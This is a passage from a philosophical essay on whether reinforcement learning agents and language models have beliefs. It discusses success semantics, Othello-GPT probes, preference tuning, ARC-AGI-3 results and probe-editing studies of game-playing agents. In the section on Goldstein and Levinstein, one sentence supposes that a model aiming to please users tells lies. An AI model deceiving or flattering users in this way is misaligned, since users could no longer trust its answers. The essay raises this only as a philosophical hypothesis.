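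*Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments* (2025) reports similar results. Reinforcement learning agents practised some pairings of a shape with a determiner or a preposition until they succeeded 80 per cent of the time. They then succeeded at least 76 per cent of the time on pairings they hadn't practised. Agents that started in the hardest setting, which had 4,800 instructions, had still not learned the task after 3.5 million episodes, whereas agents that had first learned the basic concepts picked up new combinations quickly.

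### When objects appear in new places

A robot policy did much worse in a test that Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) report in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*. They put five objects on a simulated table with five regions and told an arm which object to grasp. Each object appeared in three of the regions during training and in one of the other two during the test. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, controlled the arm. It was trained on recordings of reinforcement learning agents that had access to the objects' exact positions.

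| Measure | Familiar pairings | New pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Grasped the named object | 44% | 0% |
| Ended within 5 cm of the named object | 100% | 2% |
| Grasped any object at some point | 57% | 31% |

The arm could still grasp things, but it no longer went to the right object. It can't have memorised just one place for each object, since each had appeared in three places. Its behaviour is more like that of the dog with a separate state for each pairing of a food with a place.

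This result bears more directly on belief than the lifting and putting tests do. An agent that follows an instruction to lift a toy helicopter has recombined an action and an object, which are parts of a goal. The robot needed to represent a familiar object as being in a place where it had never appeared, which is much more like thinking for the first time that Sally is short. A policy could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

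The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that reinforcement learning produces recombination and imitation doesn't. They do suggest that variety in training matters more than quantity. Hill and colleagues' agents improved when they practised "not" with more objects. When Emukpere and colleagues scattered the same five objects over the whole table, SmolVLA succeeded only 2 per cent of the time, and increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 made no real difference. A larger model, π0.5, improved slightly with more data but reached only 6 per cent.

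### Parts inside the network

Success on new combinations is evidence of what a policy can do, but only indirectly of how its network stores information. Clarke argues that if a creature's representations recombine, the best explanation is that they have parts with fixed meanings. He accepts that this isn't decisive, since a system without such parts could be wired to behave the same way. Hurley thinks the internal arrangement needn't mirror the structure of thought. In her view, a creature could be rational even if its brain's wiring were as hard to interpret as a bowl of spaghetti. Evans also based the constraint on separate abilities, not separate symbols, so success on new combinations may be enough for him if the same abilities explain it.

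A representationalist will want to look inside the network. A researcher could train a probe to read an object's position from the network's activations in scenes with cups and saucers, then test it on scenes with cans. If the probe still works, the network probably encodes position in the same way for different objects. She could then find a change to the activations that sends the arm to the right when a cup is on the left, and make the same change when a can is on the left. If the arm again goes to the right, one part of the network's state has the same function in both cases.

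Neither Hill and colleagues nor Emukpere and colleagues ran this test. The Sokoban network comes close to having the right kind of parts, since activity in its "down" channel means the same thing on every square, but its designers had already given it a memory laid out like the board. Conversely, a network might encode objects and places separately and still fail on new pairings because the part that chooses movements uses those encodings poorly. A probe would then find parts that the policy's behaviour did not reveal.

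### Two opposite rankings

Language models do well on many recombination tests. A current model that can describe a hawk diving on a beetle can also describe a beetle diving on a hawk, and it can reason about either. Models still make mistakes, but *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding them for correct final outputs improved their scores on several benchmarks. The tasks include turning a new instruction such as "jump twice and turn left" into a sequence of familiar actions.

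The Breakout network, with its single aim and handful of moves, has nothing like this range. A text-trained model's states recombine far more freely, but the success criterion ranks the Breakout network higher because its moves succeed or fail depending on where the ball lands. A text-trained model has never learned from the results of an action, so it is much less clear which successes could determine what its states are about.

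If belief requires both recombination and successful action, neither system is a good candidate. Hill and colleagues' agent is a better one, because it can carry out instructions that were not in its training, and it fails when it goes to the wrong object.

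## Why models trained only on text fit the criterion badly

To work out what the farm dog's state B1 was about, the observer needed an action, a desire she could vary, and the conditions under which each action got the dog what it wanted. Suppose she tries the same procedure on a model trained only on text. Given the words "The capital of Australia is", the model assigns the highest probability to "Canberra". It is natural to say the model believes Canberra is the capital of Australia.

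### What a correct prediction depends on

The only thing in the model's training that resembles success is giving a high probability to the token the writer actually used. Training scores each prediction by its loss, and lower is better:

loss = −log P(actual next token | text so far)

If the text continues with "Canberra", a model that gave it a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 (using natural logarithms). The loss depends only on this probability. The observer can vary the text but not the model's goal.

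| Text so far | Likely prediction | When the prediction succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| An encyclopedia entry: "The capital of Australia is" | Canberra | The entry continues with "Canberra" |
| A student's confession: "I always thought the capital of Australia was" | Sydney | The student wrote "Sydney" |
| A novel in which Melbourne is the capital: "They reached the capital," | Melbourne | The novelist wrote "Melbourne" |

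When a model is trained only on text, its success depends on what people wrote. If everyone who wrote about Australia had been wrong about its capital, the model would have done best by repeating the mistake. A thirsty dog that is wrong about where the pond is will stay thirsty, even if many other dogs make the same mistake. Success semantics therefore gives the model's states contents about text, such as that writers usually follow "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra".

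A network trained only to predict text may learn to translate or solve mathematical problems, and its activations may carry plenty of information about Australia. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that such a model contains only facts about word order, which confuses the task that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Still, the success of the model's predictions gives no reason to say that its states are about Australia rather than about texts on Australia.

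### Outputs without consequences

It is also doubtful that a prediction is an action. Butlin counts DQN as an agent but denies that models trained only on text are agents. Unlike DQN's learning rule, the loss above has no term for an output's consequences.

When people use the model to write, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so each output becomes part of the next input. Choosing a word for what it makes possible later would then be useful. But Butlin argues that the model can't have learned to do this, because its outputs never affected its inputs during training and it had no way to evaluate whole sequences.

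Some translation programs do seem to choose words for what can follow them. They use a method called beam search, which drafts several sentences and compares their probabilities before producing anything. Suppose "The" has a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "A" has 0.4, but the best way to finish the sentence has a probability of 0.2 after "The" and 0.5 after "A":

Best sentence starting with "The": 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

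Best sentence starting with "A": 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

A program that chose one word at a time would start with "The", whereas beam search starts with "A". Butlin replies that the output of beam search is the whole sentence, and that the program doesn't choose this sentence for its effect on later inputs. He would say the same of a language model that had learned to look ahead internally, if it did so only to predict the next word better.

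This reply depends on how one separates drafting from acting, which Abel and colleagues would call a choice of frame. If each word counts as an output, beam search does choose "A" for the sake of what follows. But a programmer added the search and the network didn't learn it, so Butlin could still deny that the program is an agent.

### Prompts as desires

The instruction served as the robot arm's desire, but a prompt doesn't do the same for a model trained only on text, because the prompt is just more text to continue. It changes which tokens are likely, but success is still a match with the text. If a text begins "Here are some false statements about Australia", the model will probably make "Canberra" less likely as the name of the capital. But if the writer then included a true statement by mistake, the best prediction would be that true statement.

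Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, suggest that a prompt can do more than this. Given a few worked examples, a text-trained model can often perform a task it was not trained to do. They cite research in which networks of the same general design carried out something like a learning procedure while processing the examples. The model may therefore form a temporary objective, and if the task concerns the world, the objective may too. This is the closest a text-trained model comes to having a desire that an observer can vary. But the model gets no feedback on whether its answer achieved anything, and its weights come from training that scored only how well its output matched the text.

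### Othello-GPT

The best evidence that predicting text can produce states about something other than text comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then become the player's. Knowing which moves are legal therefore requires knowing whose discs are on which squares.

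In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves, without the rules or a board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found directions in its activations that encode whether each square is empty, holds the current player's disc ("mine") or holds the opponent's disc ("yours"), as Coelho Mollo and Millière recount.

Nanda and colleagues also edited these states. When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Suppose three neighbouring squares in a row are empty, "yours" and "mine", in that order. The player can move to the empty square, because this traps the disc in the middle. If a researcher changes the middle square's state to "mine", that row has no disc to trap, and the network should stop predicting the move unless another line makes it legal.

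The success of these predictions also depends on more than habits of writing. Suppose two people are playing a game, and one turns over a disc too many without either noticing. Their later moves will fit the discs on the table rather than the position the listed moves should have produced. If the network relies on the listed moves, some of its predictions will fail. An observer can therefore exclude the content "the listed moves leave an opponent's disc here" and keep "there is an opponent's disc here". She can't do this if a computer generated the lists, because there are no physical discs that could differ from the position the listed moves produce.

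The altered predictions count as actions if an action is any output that succeeds under some condition, but by that standard so does the closing of a thermostat's switch. The stricter conditions that exclude the thermostat are harder for Othello-GPT to meet. It learned to predict moves, not to win, so predicting a disastrous move is a success if the player made that move. An observer can't see how the same state would guide the network if its goal were to lose or to finish quickly. Someone could let Othello-GPT play by making its most probable move each time, but it would never have learned from the results of a move. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that it works through sequences of moves to find a way to win.

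Some research suggests that Othello-GPT tracks the board with a "bag of heuristics", many separate local rules that sometimes conflict. It may be more like the imaginary insect with forty reflexes than a player with a single picture of the game. Still, editing the encoded board changes the model's predictions. This encoding is about as good a candidate for representing a board as anything in the Sokoban network, but it guides predictions, whereas the Sokoban network's states guide moves.

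### Selecting for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask only whether anything inside a language model is about the world outside language. They do not claim that these models have beliefs or minds. For a state to be about something, they require that it carry information about that thing, and that evolution, learning or training preserved the state because it carried that information. The first condition is easy to meet, since people who live in the world wrote the training text, and people also learn about quarks and ancient cities from books.

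Their main argument for the second condition concerns preference tuning, a later stage of training in which people compare a model's responses and training makes the preferred ones more likely. Suppose the judges consider only factual accuracy, and prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the model's answer about Australia's capital. Training then preserves whatever internal states helped produce the true answer, because success now depends on which city is the capital. The model can have such states and still make mistakes, just as a frog with a state for detecting food can still snap at a pellet.

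This argument is compatible with the difficulties above, because a model is no longer trained only on text after preference tuning. It suggests that further training can change what a model's states are about. However, the new contents may not be quite what Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose, because success depends on what the judges accept, which matches the facts only as far as the judges know them. If all the judges thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney", and the true answer would fail.

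Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that preference tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model has content. Models such as GPT-3 produced impressive text without it. But how impressive a model is has little to do with what its success depends on, which a short period of training can change. In a later Brains Blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that such training has become increasingly central to what models can do.

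They argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough by itself. There are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations, so a network that keeps track of the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises wordings. Training should then favour states that track what the text is about. Their main example is Othello-GPT. They expect this to happen only in limited domains, because most writing isn't governed by strict rules.

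Grindrod imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model could become very good at predicting that language, although its states would have nothing in the world to be about. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a model of ordinary text has to track regularities in the text that come from the world. That is a good reason to think the two models would carry different information. But success for both would mean predicting the next token correctly, so success semantics gives no reason to say that only one of them represents the world.

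### Borrowed contact with the world

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023), Florin Cojocariu argues that preference tuning doesn't give a model contact with the world either. A frog goes hungry when its fly detector misfires, so the same animal that has states about flies suffers when those states are wrong. With a language model, the judges are in touch with the world, and the model receives only a number reflecting their verdict on some text. In Cojocariu's view, the model's connection to the world is derived from theirs.

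Borrowing a standard from other people may matter less than Cojocariu thinks. People also set the standard for DQN in Breakout when they decided that breaking a brick should earn a point. After that, the ball's position determined whether the paddle hit it, whatever anyone believed. In preference tuning, a judge's opinion decides each case, so nothing plays the role of the ball.

Cojocariu also distinguishes having causes in the world from being coupled to it. If the fly disappears, the frog's detector turns off. Fires are among the distant causes of a language model's states, since people who had seen fires wrote about them, but the model's states don't change when a fire goes out. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because outside is now a lethal vacuum. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until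 someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

This alone doesn't show that the model represents nothing. A frozen DQN wouldn't adapt to a new game either, and a settler who trusted an old book about Mars would still have beliefs, though false ones. But her beliefs would cause her problems, while the text-trained model would predict Earth writing as successfully on Mars as on Earth, which again suggests that its predictions are about the writing. Cojocariu goes further, holding that a connection to the world starts with an organism's own experience of it. Success semantics doesn't require this, and such a requirement would also exclude the Breakout network.

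### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Someone who thinks that belief consists in patterns of behaviour may see no need to ask about success. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, holds that to believe something is to have certain dispositions, whatever the internal machinery, including dispositions to act and speak, to have conscious experiences such as surprise, and to draw conclusions. A system without consciousness would therefore be at best a borderline believer. He introduces the term "belief\*" for systems that may have only the other dispositions.

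A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it reliably outputs this when asked, uses it where relevant, rarely contradicts it, draws the obvious consequences and doesn't change its answer without new evidence. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked the chatbot Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought it was probably wrong to credit the models of the time with beliefs\* about such things, though their answers were already stable on well-known facts like the capital of France. He noted that the situation was changing fast.

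A model trained only on text is a worse candidate for belief than a chatbot that has had further training, because it continues whatever text it receives. It will name Canberra as Australia's capital after an encyclopedia entry, and Sydney after a student's confession of getting the answer wrong. A novelist can also write a character who gets the capital wrong, but she sometimes speaks for herself, and text prediction gives the model no occasion to do so.

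Schwitzgebel's account also leaves open what gives the model's output its meaning, a question that success semantics tries to answer. His test for belief\* takes for granted that the output means that Paris is the capital of France.

A representationalist could look for beliefs inside the model instead. Millière and Buckner describe experiments by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann on probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. They had apparently been detecting something that tends to accompany truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. This failure of the probes leaves open whether the model has a state that tracks truth.

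### Meaning without belief

Grindrod explains how a model's sentences could have meaning even if the model has no beliefs. One explanation adapts Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans calls some people producers, because they deal with a thing directly and add to what their community knows about it. Consumers use the name by drawing on that shared knowledge, as everyone now does with "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that language models are only consumers. They can use "Canberra" to refer to the city, but only because other speakers have had more direct contact with it.

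The other explanation comes from Millikan, who holds that words are conventions that survive because they do something useful for speakers and hearers. A sentence gets its meaning from this history, and a speaker needn't have any particular mental state when she uses it. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand hasn't said anything, because the sentence's usefulness to people didn't help produce the marks. Grindrod argues that this usefulness does help produce a language model's output, since the model learned from a vast record of people using words for particular purposes. Even if the model learned only where words occur, where they occur depends largely on what people use them for.

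If Grindrod is right, a text-trained model's sentences are like the honeybee's dance, which has content without being a belief. This would explain why the model seems to have beliefs about everything. The contents come from the language, and an observer who reads the output mistakes them for contents of the model's own states. Some of those states may still have contents too, as Othello-GPT's appear to.

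### Training or architecture

A text-trained model has many apparent contents that are only loosely tied to success, whereas the Breakout network's few contents are closely tied to it. The table separates differences due to training from those due to architecture (how the network is built).

| | Breakout network | Text-trained model | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of outputs during training | Each move affects the next screen | None | Training |
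| What counts as success | Breaking bricks | Matching the writer's next token | Training |
| What an observer can vary | The game, but not the aim | The text, but not what counts as success | Training, and for Breakout the lack of a goal input |
| Apparent contents | A few, such as where the ball will land | Very many, on almost any subject | Mostly the training data |
| Effect of getting the world wrong | The paddle misses | Often none, since a false sentence can be the right prediction | Training |
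| Input | The last four frames | A long stretch of text | Architecture |
| Output | A value for each of four moves | A probability for every token | Architecture |

Most of the differences that matter to success semantics come from training. The copy of DQN that learned by matching recorded moves has the same weakness as a text-trained model, although it plays Breakout. Developers made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further with rewards based on human judgments, using the same kind of network. Butlin thinks transformers, the design behind most language models, are especially well suited to one route to agency because they are good at predicting what comes next. A chatbot that could predict how a user would respond, evaluate the resulting conversation and choose its words accordingly would be acting for the sake of later results.

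Adding senses doesn't supply the missing connection to successful action. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues trained a network on pictures of the board as well as lists of moves. The pictures improved its predictions and made its internal representations more robust to irrelevant changes, but the network was still only predicting moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue similarly that attaching a language model to a robot, so that it translates commands for a separate controller, doesn't by itself give the model's states new contents. They see more promise in robot models whose training connects what the robot senses and does with whether it succeeds.

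Rewards don't supply everything needed for desire either. According to Millière and Buckner, Butlin has more recently argued that desires require a coherent set of goals that the system has learned and uses in practical reasoning. Most systems built on language models fall short of this standard because their designers specify the goals. For the observer's purposes, a goal that someone else chose is enough, as it was with the robot arm. If researchers rewarded Othello-GPT for winning when told to win and losing when told to lose, the observer could check whether its state for an opponent's disc guided both kinds of play.

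## Language models acting in games and grid worlds

To play a game, a language model needs a surrounding program, which developers call a harness. The harness describes the situation to the model, takes a move from its answer, makes that move and describes the result. The model and harness together form a language model agent, which has three features that a text-trained model alone lacks. Its outputs change what it receives next, as the Breakout network's moves do. The rules of the game determine whether a move worked, regardless of what people have written about such games. An observer can also vary the agent's aim by prompting it to fetch a key or to avoid it.

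### What behaviour in games suggests

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that almost every theory of belief allows language model agents to have beliefs. On one of these theories, Robert Stalnaker's, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. This is close to success semantics, but it also covers what it is to have a belief. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language model agents. Each resident keeps a written record of what it observes, and a language model uses the record to plan the resident's day. One resident, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town and asked what activities they would like. Without that goal, its conversations would have little in common. But Goldstein and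 Kirk-Giannini accept that on Stalnaker's view a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs too, so the liberality objection still needs an answer.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, where they discuss experiments with the Ultimatum Game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had already played the responder. A later version didn't, but it asked for less as the responder if it had already been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think these results suggest an ability to reason about other players, but they could also be a simpler effect of having the earlier rounds in the text. Coding agents are a better example, since they split a task into parts, test their work and change course when a plan fails.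 Beliefs about the code and a desire to do what the user asked are a natural explanation for this behavior.

Goldstein and Levinstein still regard the question as open. An agent's goals come from a user's prompt, and each session typically starts with no memory of the last. They think the most serious threat is instability, because slightly rewording a prompt can change what a model does. This would also make it harder for an observer to compare the agent's actions under several desires, since rewording the goal might affect the agent in other ways too.

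They suggest two replies. Perhaps each session creates a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, in which case the observer could make her comparisons within one session. Or perhaps the model has one stable aim across sessions, such as pleasing the user, and its inconsistent answers are lies. The second reply is harder to test, because almost any answer might please somebody.

### Games without instructions

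A model may have read a good deal about the Ultimatum Game, but the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced games designed to be unlike existing ones. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or what counts as winning. The designers checked that a million random moves wouldn't complete any level after the first. Scores depend on how many actions the agent takes compared with people. People can solve every game, but in March 2026 the leading AI models scored below 1 per cent.

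Scores then rose quickly, though they depended heavily on the harness. The official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI tripled the model's score by keeping its reasoning and condensing long histories. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports a still larger improvement from a harness with a memory and a model of the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's results from two setups.

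| Date (2026) | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Official | Below 1% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official, reasoning discarded after each action | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Model alone, 25 public games | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | NVIDIA's harness, same 25 games | 85.1% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard, model keeps only the notes it chooses | 62.7% |
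| September | GPT-6 Astra | Adapted to the provider, reasoning kept between requests | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | Probably adapted | 100% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Probably adapted | 99.09% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Probably adapted | 97.72% |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that gives one score per model and doesn't list the setups used. Its score for GPT-6, 99.95 per cent, matches the model's score with the adapted setup, so the later scores probably come from similar setups.

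Bennett denied that a thermostat has beliefs because a single link from stimulus to response explains everything it does. No such link could explain success at new games whose rules and aims the agent has to discover. The results also weaken the worry that an agent's goals come from its prompt, because the agent is asked to play but has to work out the aim itself.

Astra's notes look like candidates for beliefs. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. If the coordinates were wrong, plans that relied on them would tend to fail. But Astra scored far higher when it also kept its earlier reasoning, so the notes must have left out something useful. It is also unclear whether any beliefs would belong to the model alone or to the model and its harness together, which is the choice of boundary that Abel and colleagues describe.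 In another setup, Astra wrote programs for each game, including one that checked its predictions against what it observed next. ARC Prize treats the results from this setup as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

The companies behind these models don't give outside researchers access to the activations, so experiments on internal states use smaller models that anyone can download.

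### A key, a door and the belief–action gap

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the language model gpt-oss-20b in a 9-by-9 grid. The agent has to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. Before each move it receives the whole grid as text and learns whether it has the key, but it gets no record of earlier moves. It then writes out its reasoning and moves left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. For comparison, they also made the model choose a move without reasoning first.

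They trained probes to decode the agent's location, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The probes gave a probability for each possible state of the game, so what they decoded resembles a Bayesian belief state. The researchers also estimated from the agent's moves how much it valued each state. They then calculated the belief–action gap, which is the value lost by making one move instead of the best one, given the decoded probabilities:

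gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made

Suppose the probes assign a probability of 0.8 to the agent being on square A and 0.2 to square B. From A, moving right leads to a state worth 3, and moving up leads to a state worth 1. From B, moving right leads to a state worth 0, and moving up leads to a state worth 3.

Right: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4

Up: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

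If the agent moves up, the gap is 1.0.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap, all decisions | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Belief–action gap, states the probes hadn't seen in training | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Location decoded exactly | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Location decoded to within one square | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Possession of the key decoded | 100% | 89.5% |
| Door open or shut decoded | 100% | 88.6% |

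Guessing among the 39 open squares would give the exact location 2.6 per cent of the time. The last five rows come from states that were not in the probes' training data.

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make an agent's moves fit its decoded state better without making that state more precise. However, a vaguer decoded state alone can shrink the gap. If the probes gave A and B a probability of 0.5 each, moving right would be worth 1.5 and moving up 2.0, so moving up would have no gap. A related measure, the loss compared with the best move in the true state, fell only from 0.681 to 0.582 over all decisions, and from 0.700 to 0.670 in the unfamiliar states. The estimated values are also rough. In states outside their training data, they predicted 29.2 per cent of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

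The clearest mismatch came from three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. When the researchers asked the model about the same situations, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three cases are few. The model also answered in a separate run, so it may have worked out only then that the way was blocked.

The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. They then compared 682 of these changes with the model's answers to six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. At least one answer changed between right and wrong in only 14 cases. The model may still be using its information about the grid, since a person planning a route can change her mind repeatedly without changing her view of where the walls are.

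### Editing the text and editing the activations

Okcu and colleagues easily changed the agent's move by changing its written reasoning. When they gave the model one situation and part of its reasoning from another, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that belonged with the borrowed reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move. Adding one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct always changed the preferred move when the model gave its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and did so 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6 per cent of cases.

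Editing activations had much less effect. When the researchers took a pattern associated with a particular move and added it to the activations for the last few words of reasoning, the model switched to that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as with a random pattern of the same size. When they replaced all the activations for those words with activations from another decision, the model switched to that decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases.

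These edits do not meet the probe-and-intervene standard because they targeted the move rather than the decoded location. The researchers also had no edit known to work on this model, so they couldn't tell whether the activations were unimportant or their method was too weak.

### Hidden cards and hidden strategies

A player who can see the whole grid has little need to remember or infer anything. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three games that hide important facts from players. In the first, two players repeatedly choose between two actions, and the model has to infer the other player's strategy. The second is a form of poker with three players and 20 cards. In the third, The Chameleon, all but one of the players know a secret word and try to identify the one who doesn't from one-word clues.

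In four of five comparisons, linear probes recovered the hidden facts more accurately than the models reported them. The exception was The Chameleon's secret word, for which the researchers had to use a different decoding method. Probes trained on the information in the prompt did about as well on only one fact, the opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past moves. For the harder facts tested, the models had apparently done some of the inference. But the decoded information reflected the first and most recent events too heavily, and over long games it drifted from what Bayes's rule requires.

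Sobotka and colleagues then edited the activations to change what the models represented about the game. This is the right kind of intervention for testing belief. The edits had only a weak effect on the models' actions. Writing the decoded information into the prompt had a stronger effect, though it didn't consistently improve play. The researchers calculated that acting optimally on the decoded information would have increased the payoff in about 95 per cent of games.

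That last figure also includes mistakes other than failing to use beliefs. In the published sample game, action B earns more than action A whatever the opponent does, yet the player chose A in some earlier rounds. A belief about the opponent wouldn't have helped there. If payoffs are random, a player has an action that is better whatever the opponent does in about half of two-by-two games. The prompt for these games also told the model to answer with a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning.

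*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) compared language models' statements with their actions, without looking at activations. Three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters played five two-player games, including two forms of poker and Liar's Dice, against four kinds of opponent. The models made about 1.2 million decisions in the main experiment. After each decision, the researchers separately prompted the model for the probability of each possible hidden state, such as each card the opponent might hold. They compared its answer with the probabilities given by Bayes's rule, assuming the opponent plays a nearly perfect strategy.

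The models' answers were off by 0.250 to 0.288 on average, where answering 50–50 when the right answer is 75–25 counts as off by 0.25. A player who never updated the starting probabilities would have done better. The models chose one of the best actions for their stated beliefs 39 to 53 per cent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 per cent for random choice.

The nearly perfect strategy varied its action in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent. In 10 of these, the model always made the same choice from the same set of legal actions, whatever other information it received, so its stated belief about the opponent can't have guided those choices. Where actions did vary with the situation, Qwen's matched its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral's 17 points more often, and OLMo's 4 points less often.

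The fixed choices came partly from making each model always produce its most probable answer. Over a slightly larger set of 46 combinations, allowing a little randomness in the answers reduced the number with completely fixed choices from 16 to 5. The mismatch between beliefs and actions may also have arisen because the question about beliefs described an opponent that nobody could exploit, whereas the request for an action didn't describe the opponent. Kingston and colleagues therefore treat the mismatch as an inconsistency in behaviour and draw no conclusion about internal beliefs.

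### Beliefs used badly, or no beliefs

These agents may have beliefs and act on them badly, as people sometimes do. The man who put on his gardening boots on the way to fetch his car presumably still believed he was going to the car. Or the decoded states may not be beliefs, because the agents' actions don't depend on them.

Success semantics allows for occasional failures to act on a belief. But if a state never affects action, there are no actions whose success could give it content. Three collisions with a wall are therefore compatible with belief, whereas a lasting failure to respond to edits of the decoded state would count against it. Okcu and colleagues didn't edit the decoded location, so their results don't show whether the model sometimes failed to act on a belief or the decoded location never affected its actions. The weak response to edits that Sobotka and colleagues found is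 better evidence that the states they decoded aren't beliefs, although those states did have some effect. They also say that what they call beliefs need not be beliefs in the philosophical sense.

A language model agent might also have beliefs that these probes miss. The grid agent's preferred move was on a shortest route at 76.7 per cent of the points the researchers checked, so information about the grid must have been guiding it somehow. The model can refer back to the grid and its own reasoning at every step, so it may not need to keep a precise location in the activations that the probes read. This would help explain why changing the text worked so much better than changing the activations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini likewise identify the beliefs of Smallville's residents with sentences in the residents' written records.

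The sentence that Okcu and colleagues added named a move, so its effect shows only that the model can follow a suggestion. A better test would add a false statement about the grid, such as that the key is in the top left corner. An agent told to fetch the key should then head for that corner, and an agent told to stay away from the key should avoid it. Researchers could also make the same change in the model's activations and check whether both agents still behave as predicted. This test would be especially useful on the models that now complete ARC-AGI-3, because a 20-billion-parameter model's trouble with walls may be weak evidence about them.
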